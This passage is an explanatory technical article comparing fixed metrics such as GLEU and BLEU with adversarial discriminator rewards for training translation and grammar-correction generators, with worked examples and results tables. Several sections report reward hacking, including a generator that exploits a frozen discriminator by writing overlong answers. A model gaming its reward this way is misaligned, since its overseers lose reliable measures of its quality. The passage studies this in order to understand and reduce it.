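| he went | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| he went to | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| he went to school | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| he went to school yesterdays | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The update makes "went" more probable and "yesterdays" less so. A single reward for the whole sentence would have given all five tokens −0.3.

The method requires a lot of computation. For a 20-token sentence with 20 completions at each step, the generator writes 3,800 extra tokens and the discriminator scores 381 sentences instead of one. Wu, Xia and colleagues called it "intolerably time-consuming" for translation. They instead sampled one translation per source sentence, gave all its tokens the same reward, and subtracted a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. Raheja and Alikaniotis did the same for error correction. This avoids nearly all the extra computation,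 but it makes the gradient estimates much noisier, and Raheja and Alikaniotis found training brittle as a result.

They also tried to get token-level rewards with less computation by using a language model as the discriminator. A language model gives each token its own probability, so it could be used to identify the faulty word without generating any completions. Training was highly unstable, which they again attributed to the single sample.

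Yang and colleagues kept the completions and varied their number. With 5 or 10 completions per token, either the generator did not improve on its starting point or training broke down. Increasing the number from 15 to 20 raised BLEU by 0.58 to 1.24 points on four Chinese–English test sets, and increasing it from 20 to 30 changed BLEU by less than 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues suspected that averages over few completions are so noisy that they often update the generator in the wrong direction.

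This is hard to reconcile with the two systems that worked with a single sample. Their different baselines may be one reason. Yang and colleagues subtracted a constant 0.5 from $D$, while a moving average changes with the discriminator's recent scores. The systems also differ in their discriminators and rewards, so the comparison does not show how many samples adversarial training needs.

### What the discriminator gets to see

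SeqGAN generated Chinese poems and political speeches from scratch, so its discriminator's only input was the text itself. Translation and error correction also have a source sentence, and a discriminator that ignores it can reward a wrong output. For example, if the source is "He go to school yesterday" and the generator returns "She likes dogs", a discriminator given only the output has no basis for a low score, because the output is a grammatical sentence.

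A sentence-pair discriminator receives the source together with the output. Its positive examples are sources with their references, and its negative examples are the same sources with the generator's outputs. Because the sources are the same on both sides, their own frequency $s(x)$ cancels:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{s(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{s(x)\,p(y \mid x) + s(x)\,q(y \mid x)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x) + q(y \mid x)}$$

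The best single-sentence discriminator compares only how often $y$ occurs overall in human text and in the generator's text. If a generator produced the human corrections but paired each one with the wrong learner's sentence, that discriminator could do no better than chance, whereas a sentence-pair discriminator would easily detect the mismatches.

Network designs differ in how early they combine the two sentences. Yang and colleagues turned each sentence separately into a list of numbers and compared the lists at the end. Wu, Xia and colleagues built a grid with a cell for every pair of a source word and an output word, then passed small windows over it as an image classifier would. The grid lets the network detect early whether a part of the source has a counterpart in the translation. Raheja and Alikaniotis used the same grid in one of their discriminators.

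They also tested the single-sentence discriminator in error correction. It gave nearly the same reward to all the uncorrected learner sentences they tried, though some had many more errors than others. A generator that fixed two errors out of three would therefore have received almost no more reward than one that fixed none. Generators trained on this reward scored lower on most of the test sets than they had after likelihood training alone.

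### How good should the discriminator be at the start?

In the third step of the loop, the discriminator's first training stops at a chosen accuracy, the share of texts that it assigns to the right author. Guessing gives 0.5 when half of the texts are human. Raheja and Alikaniotis trained seven discriminators to starting accuracies between 0.6 and 0.9 and ran adversarial training with each. Correction quality on the development data was best with starting accuracies between 0.7 and 0.75, and poor at 0.6, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.9.

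In translation, Yang and colleagues compared discriminators with starting accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. An accuracy of around 0.8 worked best and the other four did badly, so they used 0.82 in their final system. Their reward gave the discriminator a weight of 0.7 and BLEU a weight of 0.3, so even including a fixed metric did not make up for a badly matched discriminator.

A weak discriminator with, for example, 60% accuracy gives scores that have little to do with whether a text looks human, so the generator learns from noise. The discriminator keeps improving in later rounds, but by then the generator may have moved away from its good starting point.

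A strong discriminator can also fail, less obviously, because its scores for poor sentences can all be close to zero. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with two discriminators that rank the same five sentences in the same order, from "I have a pen which writes well" down to "pen a pen pen I am". The first gives the three ungrammatical sentences at the bottom scores of $10^{-10}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-20}$. The second gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the generator has just sampled those three, subtracting the mean from the second list leaves +0.1, 0 and −0.1, which pushes the generator towards "I have pen a". Doing the same with the first list leaves values too small to move the generator's parameters. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ does not help, because it is almost equal to $D$ when $D$ is small.

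Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same flat region when generating images, and suggested training the generator to raise $\log D$ instead. This would separate the first discriminator's scores again, giving −23, −35 and −46. The error-correction system and the translation system of Wu, Xia and colleagues kept the version with the flat region.

Yang and colleagues offered a different explanation, that a strong discriminator penalises everything the generator writes, so the generator cannot learn what a right answer looks like. Their fixed baseline of 0.5 is consistent with this. If every sample gets a $D$ of 0.02, the discriminator's part of the reward is always −0.48, and the update lowers the probability of whatever the generator wrote. The effect of a constant penalty cancels on average, but not over the few outputs sampled for a single update.

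Stopping the discriminator's training early keeps its scores soft enough to compare one output with another. A network that has memorised the references can approach 100% accuracy on its training data by scoring every other sentence near 0, including good paraphrases. Early stopping seems to conflict with the theory, because the result that the generator ends up matching humans assumes the best possible discriminator at every step. Yu and colleagues accordingly argued that the reward is meaningful only if the discriminator can consistently separate real from unnatural text. But the best discriminator in the formula is not the most accurate one on a training set, since its score, $p/(p+q)$, stays well away from 0 and 1 for sentences that humans and the generator both write often.

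The best discriminator accuracy for training the generator may be lower in error correction because the generator's output is more often identical to the reference. The discriminator cannot tell identical pairs apart, so if a fifth of the outputs match their references exactly, no discriminator can be expected to exceed 0.9 accuracy overall. An accuracy of 0.8 would then mean a fairly strong discriminator. But the two sweeps differed in generator and reward as well as task, and neither value is a safe default for a new system.

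The learning rate in later training, which sets the size of each update, also needs tuning, mainly for the generator. When Wu, Xia and colleagues varied the discriminator's rate, it had little effect on how BLEU developed. For the generator, a rate of 0.02 worked well, 0.002 was slow, and 0.2 made training unstable.

### Ranking instead of classifying

Since only the differences between outputs matter to the policy gradient, some researchers replaced the probability $D$ with a rank. The simplest version, which Lu and colleagues call bootstrapped ranking activation, sorts the outputs in a batch by $D$ and computes each reward from the output's position. The two lists of pen sentences would then get identical rewards.

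Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, built the comparison into the discriminator. Their network turns a sentence $s$ and a randomly chosen human sentence $u$ into lists of numbers and measures their similarity $\alpha(s, u)$, the cosine of the angle between the lists, which lies between −1 and 1. It then compares $s$ with a set of competitors:

$$P(s \mid u) = \frac{e^{\gamma\, \alpha(s,u)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\gamma\, \alpha(s',u)}}$$

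The sum runs over $s$ and its competitors, which are human sentences if the generator wrote $s$. The reward is the average of $P$ over several choices of $u$. Training the ranker raises the scores of human sentences and lowers those of generated ones, while training the generator pushes the scores of generated sentences back up.

The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. Suppose a generated sentence has a similarity of 0.5 and the one human-written sentence it competes with has 0.8. The generated sentence scores 0.43 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.05 with $\gamma = 10$. At $\gamma = 1$ it could never score below 0.12, however good the ranker became, because the two similarities differ by at most 2. A low $\gamma$ keeps rewards away from zero, but it also shrinks the differences between the rewards of different outputs.

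### Learning a reward for every token

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers assume that human writers are maximising some unknown reward and try to recover it from their texts. In *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a network to give every token a reward, and added these rewards up to a total $R(y)$ for each text $y$. They assumed that humans write a text with probability proportional to $e^{R(y)}$, so one more point of reward makes a text about 2.7 times as probable. Training the reward network raises $R$ on human texts and lowers it on the generator's, much as training a discriminator does with its score. They alternated between training the reward network and the generator, and got their best results with ten rounds of reward training for each round of generator training.

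The generator maximises the average of $R$ plus its own entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over different texts. The entropy term changes the best strategy from writing the single highest-scoring text every time to writing each text as often as the reward network predicts humans would.

Despite its different starting point, this method arrives at nearly the same signal as a discriminator. In the generator's update, the entropy term subtracts $\log q$ from the reward, and if the reward network is accurate, $R$ equals $\log p$ plus a constant. The text's total weight is therefore

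$$R - \log q = \log \frac{p}{q} + \text{constant}$$

and $\log(p/q)$ is what one gets from the best discriminator by computing $\log\big(D/(1-D)\big)$. The practical difference is that the reward network has to learn only $p$, while the generator supplies its own $q$ exactly. A discriminator has to learn both, and its estimate of $q$ is out of date after every update of the generator. Shi and colleagues did not escape the cost of completing partial sentences, though. A token's own reward does not show where the sentence is heading, so they still sampled continuations to estimate the rewards to come.

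## How do the two rewards differ as training signals?

A fixed metric and a discriminator can both supply the reward in the policy gradient, but their numbers behave differently during training.

| | Fixed metric (GLEU) | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Human text needed | A reference for every scored output | Examples to train the classifier |
| During training | Stays the same | Changes with each update |
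| Range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 for $D$, 0 upwards for $-\log(1-D)$ |
| Cost | Counting n-grams | Running and retraining a second network |
| Ideal result | The output with the best average score | The same mix of outputs that humans write |

### Inputs, range and cost

GLEU can only score an output that has a reference. A trained discriminator can score an output for any input, so the generator could in principle also train on sentences that nobody has translated or corrected. However, the adversarial systems for translation and error correction took their inputs only from the paired data that supplied the references.

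A GLEU score of 0.7 means the same thing throughout training, but the meaning of a $D$ score depends on the discriminator's current parameters. A rising average $D$ may mean that the generator has improved or that the discriminator has got worse, so researchers need another measure to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues stopped after ten evaluations on development data without improvement, and Raheja and Alikaniotis also relied on development data. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers. They kept the version that a separate model, GPT-4o, rated highest, provided its answers had an acceptable length.

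Counting n-grams takes almost no time compared with generating a sentence. A discriminator adds a second network to run and train. In the system of Chi and colleagues, it was as large as the generator because it started as a copy with one extra output for the score. Yang and colleagues reported training a Transformer for Chinese–English translation for about 15 hours with likelihood training and another 20 hours with adversarial training. Most of those 20 hours may have been spent completing partial sentences, which their method also requires when BLEU is the only reward, so we can't tell from these figures how much time the discriminator added.

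A neural reward can also be fast to compute. *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) introduced SIMILE, a similarity score that averages the stored vectors for the word pieces in each of two sentences and compares the averages. On a graphics processor, it ran about 20 times faster than METEOR, an older translation metric.

### Where perfect training would lead

Suppose that for one learner's sentence, human correctors write correction A 40% of the time, B 30% and C 30%. An overlap metric gives 1 to identical texts, 0.5 to A and B, 0.3 to A and C, and 0.8 to B and C. If references occur in the human proportions, the expected scores are

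$$
\begin{aligned}
A &: 0.4(1) + 0.3(0.5) + 0.3(0.3) = 0.64 \\
B &: 0.4(0.5) + 0.3(1) + 0.3(0.8) = 0.74 \\
C &: 0.4(0.3) + 0.3(0.8) + 0.3(1) = 0.66
\end{aligned}
$$

A generator that writes A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ gets an average reward of $0.64a + 0.74b + 0.66c$. Moving probability from A or C to B always raises this average, so a generator that maximises it perfectly writes B every time. B scores highest because it overlaps well with both alternatives, although people write A more often. A generator that matched the human proportions would average only 0.676, and the policy gradient would lower the probability of A because A's score is below that average.

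The same reasoning applies to any fixed reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show that maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the best-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie for the highest score. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the generator tried every possible text.

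At the ideal adversarial equilibrium, every $D$ is 1/2 and the proportions stay at 40/30/30. Maximum likelihood training has the same ideal endpoint, since it also rewards a generator for matching the frequencies in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches this equilibrium, but they assumed networks of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and small changes made directly to the generator's probabilities. They acknowledged that the guarantee does not carry over to real training, which changes network parameters instead.

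The equilibrium also depends on updating the discriminator. Suppose that likelihood training has left the generator writing A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The best discriminator, $p/(p+q)$, gives these rewards:

| Correction | Human $p$ | Generator $q$ | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.39 |

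If the discriminator is frozen here, its rewards are three fixed numbers, and a generator that perfectly maximises reward always writes C. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes each generator update in standard adversarial training as a "partial collapse" towards such a single output. According to *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017), these partial collapses can end in mode collapse that the generator never recovers from.

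Retraining the discriminator reverses the incentive. Once the generator writes C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, the best discriminator gives C a reward of only 0.27, compared with 3.71 for A and 3.43 for B. Freezing the discriminator again at this point would make a reward-maximising generator switch to A. The generator needs small steps and frequent discriminator updates to settle at 40% A, 30% B and 30% C instead of jumping between single outputs.

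Most real systems also add a term that holds the generator back. One common choice is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the generator's probabilities move away from their starting values $q_0$. With penalty weight $\beta$, Korbak and colleagues give the optimum as

$$q^*(y) \propto q_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Keeping a likelihood term has a similar effect. If its weight is $\alpha$, setting the derivatives to zero gives $q(y) = \alpha\,p(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies both formulas to the example, with the human proportions as $q_0$ and the Google team's likelihood weight of 0.017 as $\alpha$:

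| Training objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal adversarial equilibrium | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Fixed metric alone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed metric with likelihood weight 0.017 | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Fixed metric with KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| Frozen discriminator alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |

How far a generator narrows its outputs therefore depends on these extra terms as well as on the reward.

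Always writing B is fine for a correction tool that shows only one answer. Picking the most probable text from the equilibrium generator would also give a single answer, A, which on average overlaps less with human corrections than B does. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation and summarisation users may care only about the single best output, but they argue that the full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is and allows better decoding. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, for example, samples many outputs and picks the one that agrees best with the others. With this overlap metric, it would choose B from the 40/30/30 generator.

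Adversarial training doesn't guarantee variety in practice either. Chi and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which the target distribution had several peaks over ten categories, but the generator could represent only one bell-shaped peak. Likelihood training spread the generator's probability over all the categories, while adversarial training concentrated it on the part of the target that the generator could match. Both methods ideally reproduce the target distribution, but they approximate it differently when the generator can't represent it exactly.

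### Is a discriminator's reward smoother?

Wu, Xia and colleagues gave two reasons why a discriminator should be a better training signal than BLEU, and Raheja and Alikaniotis repeated both for GLEU in almost the same words. The first is that a discriminator's reward is much smoother, since n-gram scores change sharply with small differences in wording, though neither team measured smoothness.

The policy gradient never differentiates the reward, so the reward doesn't have to be smooth. It does help if the reward gives partial credit, scoring a near miss higher than a bad miss. N-gram metrics do this poorly. GLEU (translation) gave "he goes to school yesterday" no more credit than the uncorrected "he go to school yesterday", and it would give the same score with "travelled" or "banana" in place of "go". When the output and reference both have five words, the metric can take at most 15 different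 values, because it counts matches out of 14 n-grams.

Wieting and colleagues measured how often such ties occur. They took the eight best candidate translations for each German sentence in their validation data and compared the scores of every pair. The two translations' scores differed in 85.1% of pairs under smoothed BLEU and in 99.0% under SIMILE. Training on SIMILE was also faster. After one pass through the data, the model trained on SIMILE had reached 28.10 BLEU, while the model trained on BLEU had reached 27.63.

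Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) found a similar difference in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, where they trained translation systems on smoothed BLEU and on BLEURT, a neural metric tuned to human ratings. The BLEURT reward rose steadily on validation data, while the BLEU reward was less stable and peaked after about 2,000 updates on Japanese–English. They pointed out that BLEU gives the same score to candidates that differ only in words missing from the reference, which happens often because beam search produces very similar sentences.

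These results support the criticism of n-gram metrics, but they do not show that a discriminator would fix the problem. Like n-gram metrics, SIMILE and BLEURT compare the output with a reference and stay fixed while the generator trains, but their scores are finer-grained. A discriminator can also give fine-grained scores, unless it is so strong that it scores nearly all of the generator's outputs close to zero.

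In Wu, Xia and colleagues' system, adversarial training raised the discriminator's score $D$ for one translation from 0.14 to 0.67, while sentence BLEU rose less than half as much, from 0.27 to 0.50. This example doesn't suggest that the discriminator is the less sensitive reward, but one translation can't settle the question. A proper test would score the same samples with both rewards, then check how often each produces ties and how well differences in its scores match human preferences.

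### What a moving target gains and costs

The other argument is that the discriminator adapts as the generator improves, while BLEU or GLEU keeps measuring the same thing. Retraining the discriminator does address a problem with learned rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a learned evaluator that stays fixed was trained on a certain range of texts, and training the generator can move its output outside that range, where the evaluator's scores are unreliable.

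Wu, Xia and colleagues cited their better test scores as support, as did Raheja and Alikaniotis. But neither team trained a generator against a frozen discriminator, so their results can't separate the benefit of updating the discriminator from the benefit of having one at all. Raheja and Alikaniotis also claimed better agreement between the generator's distribution and the human one. Their evidence was F0.5, which scores one output per sentence and so can't measure whether the generator produces alternative outputs in the right proportions.

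Chi and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with a continually updated one, using GPT-5-Chat's answers in place of human text. They first trained the generator on those answers for one pass through the data. For the frozen version, they then trained a discriminator on this generator's outputs for two passes and used it unchanged as the reward. Within about 300 updates, the generator was exploiting this reward by producing overlong answers of up to 1,300 tokens. This did not happen when the discriminator was continually updated.

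This experiment is good evidence for updating a discriminator, though it used only one set-up and the visible symptom was answer length. It is weaker evidence about fixed metrics, which it didn't include. A frozen discriminator can fail when it scores texts unlike those it was trained on. GLEU isn't trained on examples, so its formula works the same way on every text, although it may still reward the wrong things.

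The discriminator's updates also have to be coordinated with the generator's. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator, but also noted that training the discriminator to its optimum at every step would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. The right schedule lies in between and has to be found by trial. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) updates the discriminator once for every five generator updates during the first 200 steps, then adapts the schedule using the average adversarial reward over the last three generator updates.

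The discriminator's initial training also matters. For one of their generators, Chi and colleagues reported a GPT-4o rating of 50.8 on chat prompts after full adversarial training. When they skipped the discriminator's initial training, the rating fell to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from training on GPT-5-Chat's answers alone. A badly prepared discriminator can therefore eliminate the whole gain from adversarial training, much as a badly chosen starting accuracy did in the translation and error-correction systems.

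Retraining the discriminator doesn't remove every mistake it shares with the generator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator and a generator that adapt to each other can settle on the same errors. It recommends basing the training signal on outside preferences or keeping the competition between the two networks strong.

### Is GLEU a special case of a discriminator?

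Raheja and Alikaniotis called GLEU essentially a special case of their sentence-pair discriminator. The comparison has some basis because GLEU (correction) and the discriminator both use the source sentence, but only GLEU also uses the reference.

An output's GLEU score depends on which reference it is compared with. The simple fix "he went to school yesterday" scored 1 on GLEU (correction) against one expert's reference and 0.54 against another's. A sentence-pair discriminator would give it the same score both times, because its only inputs are the source and the output.

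Averaging GLEU over all the references that people might write would give a score that depends only on the source and the output. A network with the discriminator's architecture could learn to predict that average, but training it as a discriminator produces different scores. In the example with corrections A, B and C, the average overlap scores stay at 0.64, 0.74 and 0.66 whatever the generator does. The best discriminator's scores depend on how often the generator writes each correction, and all become 1/2 at equilibrium.

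Giving the discriminator the reference as a third input would not help, because the human examples in its training data are the references themselves. It could recognise human text just by checking whether the output was identical to the reference. The reward would then be high for an exact copy and low for everything else, with even less partial credit than GLEU. The discriminator therefore has to work without the reference and learn from many other sentences what a correct output looks like.

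### The case for a fixed metric

A fixed metric compares the output with a correct answer, which a discriminator has to infer. Suppose a German sentence gives a meeting's day as "Donnerstag" and the reference translation is "The meeting is on Thursday". If the generator writes "Tuesday" instead, the translation version of GLEU falls to 10/14, or 0.71, and the calculation doesn't use the German sentence. Because the output is still fluent, a discriminator can penalise the mistake only if it has learned what "Donnerstag" means. However, GLEU deducts just as much for the harmless abbreviation "Thurs".

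Fixed metrics are also easier to reproduce and inspect. Two teams that use the same program and references get the same score for the same output. To reproduce a discriminator's reward, they would need its parameters from the same moment in training. A GLEU score also breaks down into countable matches, and one can tell from the formula in advance that the version of GLEU for error correction encourages more editing than BLEU. Raheja and Alikaniotis had to test their single-sentence discriminator on uncorrected sentences to learn that it barely distinguished a few errors from many.

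*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support for rewards based on known answers. It reports that verifiable rewards, which check an output against an objective criterion, hold up under much longer training than networks that predict human preferences. GLEU also scores outputs against a fixed, known answer, but it measures resemblance and can mark down a correct output, so it probably has only part of this advantage. The paper's remedy for preference rewards is adaptive. A language model periodically reads the generator's outputs and writes new penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage.

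GLEU may still be a useful reward even though it agrees only modestly with human judges. Wieting and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, which found that BLEU was a robust target for training older, statistical translation systems and that the best metrics for training were not always the best for evaluation. SIMILE, a more recent metric, agreed with human ratings of translations less well than METEOR did, but systems trained on it got better human ratings than systems trained on BLEU in three of four languages. In the fourth, Turkish, their translations were rated worse and were often repetitive.

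Researchers can also combine the two rewards. Yang and colleagues added BLEU to the discriminator's score to give the generator a specific, fixed goal. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so they were simple to combine. Raheja and Alikaniotis left GLEU out of their discriminator's reward, arguing that metrics based on references are too limiting for error correction.

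## Which reward worked better in grammatical error correction?

Raheja and Alikaniotis compared the two rewards directly and found that generators trained on a sentence-pair discriminator scored higher on all three test sets than generators trained on GLEU (in this section, always the error-correction version). But they measured success by F0.5 alone and sampled only one output per sentence. Three years earlier, Sakaguchi and colleagues had sampled twenty, and people preferred their GLEU-trained generator to one trained with likelihood alone.

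### Training on GLEU

Sakaguchi and colleagues trained on 720,000 pairs of learner sentences and corrections. About 667,000 came from Lang-8, a website where users correct each other's writing in a foreign language. Another 32,000 came from exam scripts (the FCE corpus) and 21,000 from student essays (the NUCLE corpus). They first ran a spelling checker over the text, and dropped sentences longer than 50 tokens and pairs whose edits exceeded half the length of the original.

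Correctors had changed only 35% of the sentences in the full Lang-8 corpus. In the rest, the source and the reference are identical, so GLEU's penalty for uncorrected errors never applies and copying the input scores 1. The generator therefore learned from the GLEU reward when to leave a sentence alone as well as when to edit it.

The generator was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a sentence one token at a time. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained one version with 900,000 likelihood updates and another with 600,000 likelihood updates followed by 600,000 updates on the GLEU reward. They kept the model from each version that did best on development data, so the reward-trained version could have had up to 300,000 more updates.

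They tested both on JFLEG, a collection of 1,501 learner sentences, 747 of which are in the test half. Each sentence has four human corrections that aim for fluent English as well as correct grammar. They also included four earlier systems. AMU, CAMB14 and NUS used older statistical translation methods, while CAMB16 was a neural system trained to maximize likelihood on 1.96 million pairs.

Training on GLEU should raise GLEU, so the human evaluation is the more informative part of the study. Sakaguchi and colleagues drew 200 sentences from the development half of JFLEG and 200 from the test half. For each sentence, two crowd workers repeatedly ranked five versions chosen at random from eight: the six systems' outputs, a human correction and the learner's original. An algorithm called TrueSkill turned the rankings into ratings, much as one would rate players from the results of many matches.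 The test results were:

| Version | GLEU (× 100) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's original | 40.54 | −0.760 |
| AMU | 44.85 | −0.168 |
| CAMB14 | 46.04 | −0.225 |
| NUS | 50.13 | −0.249 |
| CAMB16 | 52.05 | −0.164 |
| Likelihood training only | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| Likelihood, then GLEU reward | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human correction | 62.37 | 1.565 |

The reward phase raised GLEU by 1.23 points and the human rating by 0.221. Each gain is about 13% of the gap between the likelihood-trained generator and the human corrections. On the development half, the human rating also rose by 0.221, from −0.052 to 0.169, and GLEU rose from 48.24 to 49.82. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported no significance test or error margins for the ratings, but the ratings rose by the same amount on two separate samples of sentences, so chance is a less likely explanation.

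The crowd workers agreed moderately well with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.556 on the development sentences and 0.492 on the test sentences. GLEU ranked the versions in nearly the same order as the workers did. The two orders were identical on the development sentences. On the test sentences, the only difference was that GLEU put NUS more than five points ahead of AMU, while the workers rated NUS slightly lower than AMU.

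The paper's sample outputs show mixed effects from the reward phase. One learner wrote "there idea" for "their ideas" and "the people money" for "other people's money". The likelihood-trained generator replaced "there idea" with "it", which lost the meaning, while the reward-trained one wrote "their idea" and added the missing possessive in "the people 's money". Another learner wrote "Fish firming uses the lots of special products such as fish meal". The reward-trained generator wrote "Fish shops use the lots of special products", which changed the meaning and kept the faulty "the lots of". The likelihood-trained generator fixed that phrase but wrote "Fish contains a lot of special products", which makes no sense.

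### GLEU against a discriminator

Raheja and Alikaniotis used a similar mix of training data, with about a million Lang-8 sentences and three smaller collections. They trained two generators, an RNN and a Transformer (a newer design that relates all the words of a sentence to each other directly). After training both by likelihood, they tried GLEU, a sentence-pair discriminator and a single-sentence discriminator as rewards. They built each discriminator both as an RNN and as a convolutional network (CNN), which passes small filters over the text.

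Their three test sets were FCE, with about 2,400 sentences from exam scripts; CoNLL-14, with 1,300 sentences from the 2014 competition; and BEA-19, with 4,400 sentences from a 2019 competition. The scores are F0.5, multiplied by 100:

| Reward | RNN: FCE | RNN: CoNLL-14 | RNN: BEA-19 | Transformer: FCE | Transformer: CoNLL-14 | Transformer: BEA-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 42.97 | 41.80 | 45.32 | 47.30 | 45.88 | 46.45 |
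| GLEU | 43.35 | 42.1 | 46.68 | 45.65 | 45.9 | 47.84 |
| Sentence pair, CNN | 46.81 | 43.46 | 48.6 | 50.04 | 47.10 | 49.13 |
| Sentence pair, RNN | 46.45 | 43.17 | 48.11 | 49.88 | 46.95 | 49.02 |
| Single sentence, CNN | 41.68 | 40.23 | 45.53 | 43.45 | 41.52 | 46.31 |
| Single sentence, RNN | 41.21 | 39.25 | 45.58 | 41.36 | 39.84 | 46.86 |

The sentence-pair discriminator beat GLEU in all twelve comparisons, by 1.05 to 4.39 points. The largest gaps were on FCE, where training on GLEU made the Transformer worse than likelihood training alone. On the other two test sets, the lead was at most 1.92 points. Compared with likelihood training alone, GLEU raised scores by an average of only 0.30 points across six cases, while the CNN sentence-pair discriminator raised them by 2.57. GLEU improved scores in five of the six cases, but one of those gains was 0.02 points.

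GLEU beat the single-sentence discriminator in every comparison, by as much as 6.06 points. In most cases, giving the discriminator access to the source sentence made a larger difference than replacing GLEU with the sentence-pair discriminator. Whether the discriminator was a CNN or an RNN made little difference as long as it received both sentences.

The single-sentence discriminator left generators worse on FCE and CoNLL-14 than after likelihood training, but on BEA-19 three of the four generators trained on it scored slightly higher than their starting points. The Transformer trained with the RNN version, for example, went from 46.45 to 46.86. These gains are small enough to be noise, so the safest reading is that the reward had little effect on BEA-19. According to the paper's text, the discriminator made generators worse, with no exception for BEA-19.

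When Raheja and Alikaniotis used the CNN sentence-pair discriminator, the Transformer's precision and recall both rose on all three test sets, so the gains did not come simply from more cautious editing. On FCE, precision rose from 60.87 to 62.53 and recall from 25.03 to 27.82. The RNN's precision rose by five points or more on FCE and BEA-19. On CoNLL-14, its precision fell by about one point, but its recall rose.

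Raheja and Alikaniotis tested these gains over likelihood training by resampling the test sentences and found them significant at the 1% level, but they reported no such test for the lead over GLEU. Resampling test sentences also doesn't show how much the scores would vary if they retrained the same generator from a different random start. The paper gives one score per condition, and its method draws a single output per sentence, which they found made training brittle. A consistent lead in twelve comparisons is still hard to attribute to chance, although the comparisons aren't independent, since each GLEU score appears in two of them and each generator in three.

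### Was the test fair to GLEU?

F0.5 is a neutral measure in one sense, because neither reward was designed to raise it. But GLEU's penalty encourages editing, while F0.5 favours caution because it weights precision more heavily than recall. A generator trained with GLEU may therefore make more edits and fix more errors but still get a lower F0.5 score.

The Transformer's F0.5 score on FCE was 47.30 after likelihood training and 45.65 after training on GLEU. A generator with a precision of 52.5 and a recall of 30 would also score 45.65. It would find five more errors out of every hundred than the likelihood-trained Transformer, and it would score higher if precision and recall had equal weight (38.2 against 35.5). The GLEU-trained Transformer may have been such a generator, or it may simply have been worse. The paper doesn't report its precision or recall, so we can't tell which from the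 F0.5 score.

GLEU scores on the test sets would have helped the comparison, but Raheja and Alikaniotis reported none. They also left out JFLEG, citing licensing restrictions, so their study shares no test set with that of Sakaguchi and colleagues. The small F0.5 gains they got from using GLEU as a reward do not contradict the gains that Sakaguchi and colleagues found. Training on one metric can improve scores on that metric much more than scores on a related one, as Ranzato and colleagues had already found with BLEU and ROUGE-2.

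There are no human ratings either. The appendix by Raheja and Alikaniotis shows how four generators corrected five learner sentences, and the discriminator-trained ones usually did better. For "I am writing for apply for the positioin of COOK", they produced "to apply", while the likelihood-trained Transformer produced "for applying". But in another sentence, the discriminator-trained Transformer moved a wrong comma instead of deleting it, producing "The best way , is definitely by air". None of the examples comes from a GLEU-trained generator, so readers can't use them to compare the two rewards, even informally.

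#### One sample or twenty

The number of samples matters because it determines what the generator's output is compared with. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared each output with 19 others for the same sentence. Raheja and Alikaniotis drew one output and compared its reward with a running average over other sentences, but GLEU varies a lot from sentence to sentence for reasons unrelated to how well the generator did.

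Suppose a 20-word sentence has one wrong word in the middle. If the generator returns it unchanged, the match counts after the penalty are 18 of 20 words, 15 of 19 bigrams, 12 of 18 trigrams and 9 of 17 four-word sequences, which gives a GLEU of 0.71. If the running average is 0.6, the update makes the uncorrected sentence more probable. With twenty samples, half unchanged and half perfectly corrected, the average for this sentence would be 0.85 and the unchanged output would get a weight of about −0.15.

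The running average makes each update much noisier, but it does not bias training in the long run, because a perfect correction of the same sentence would get a stronger push upwards (+0.40 instead of +0.11). The discriminator's reward had the same problem in this experiment, so the single sample can't by itself explain why GLEU did worse. But the experiment doesn't show how well GLEU would have done with the twenty samples used in 2017, or whether the discriminator would have improved as much with them.

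#### Tuning

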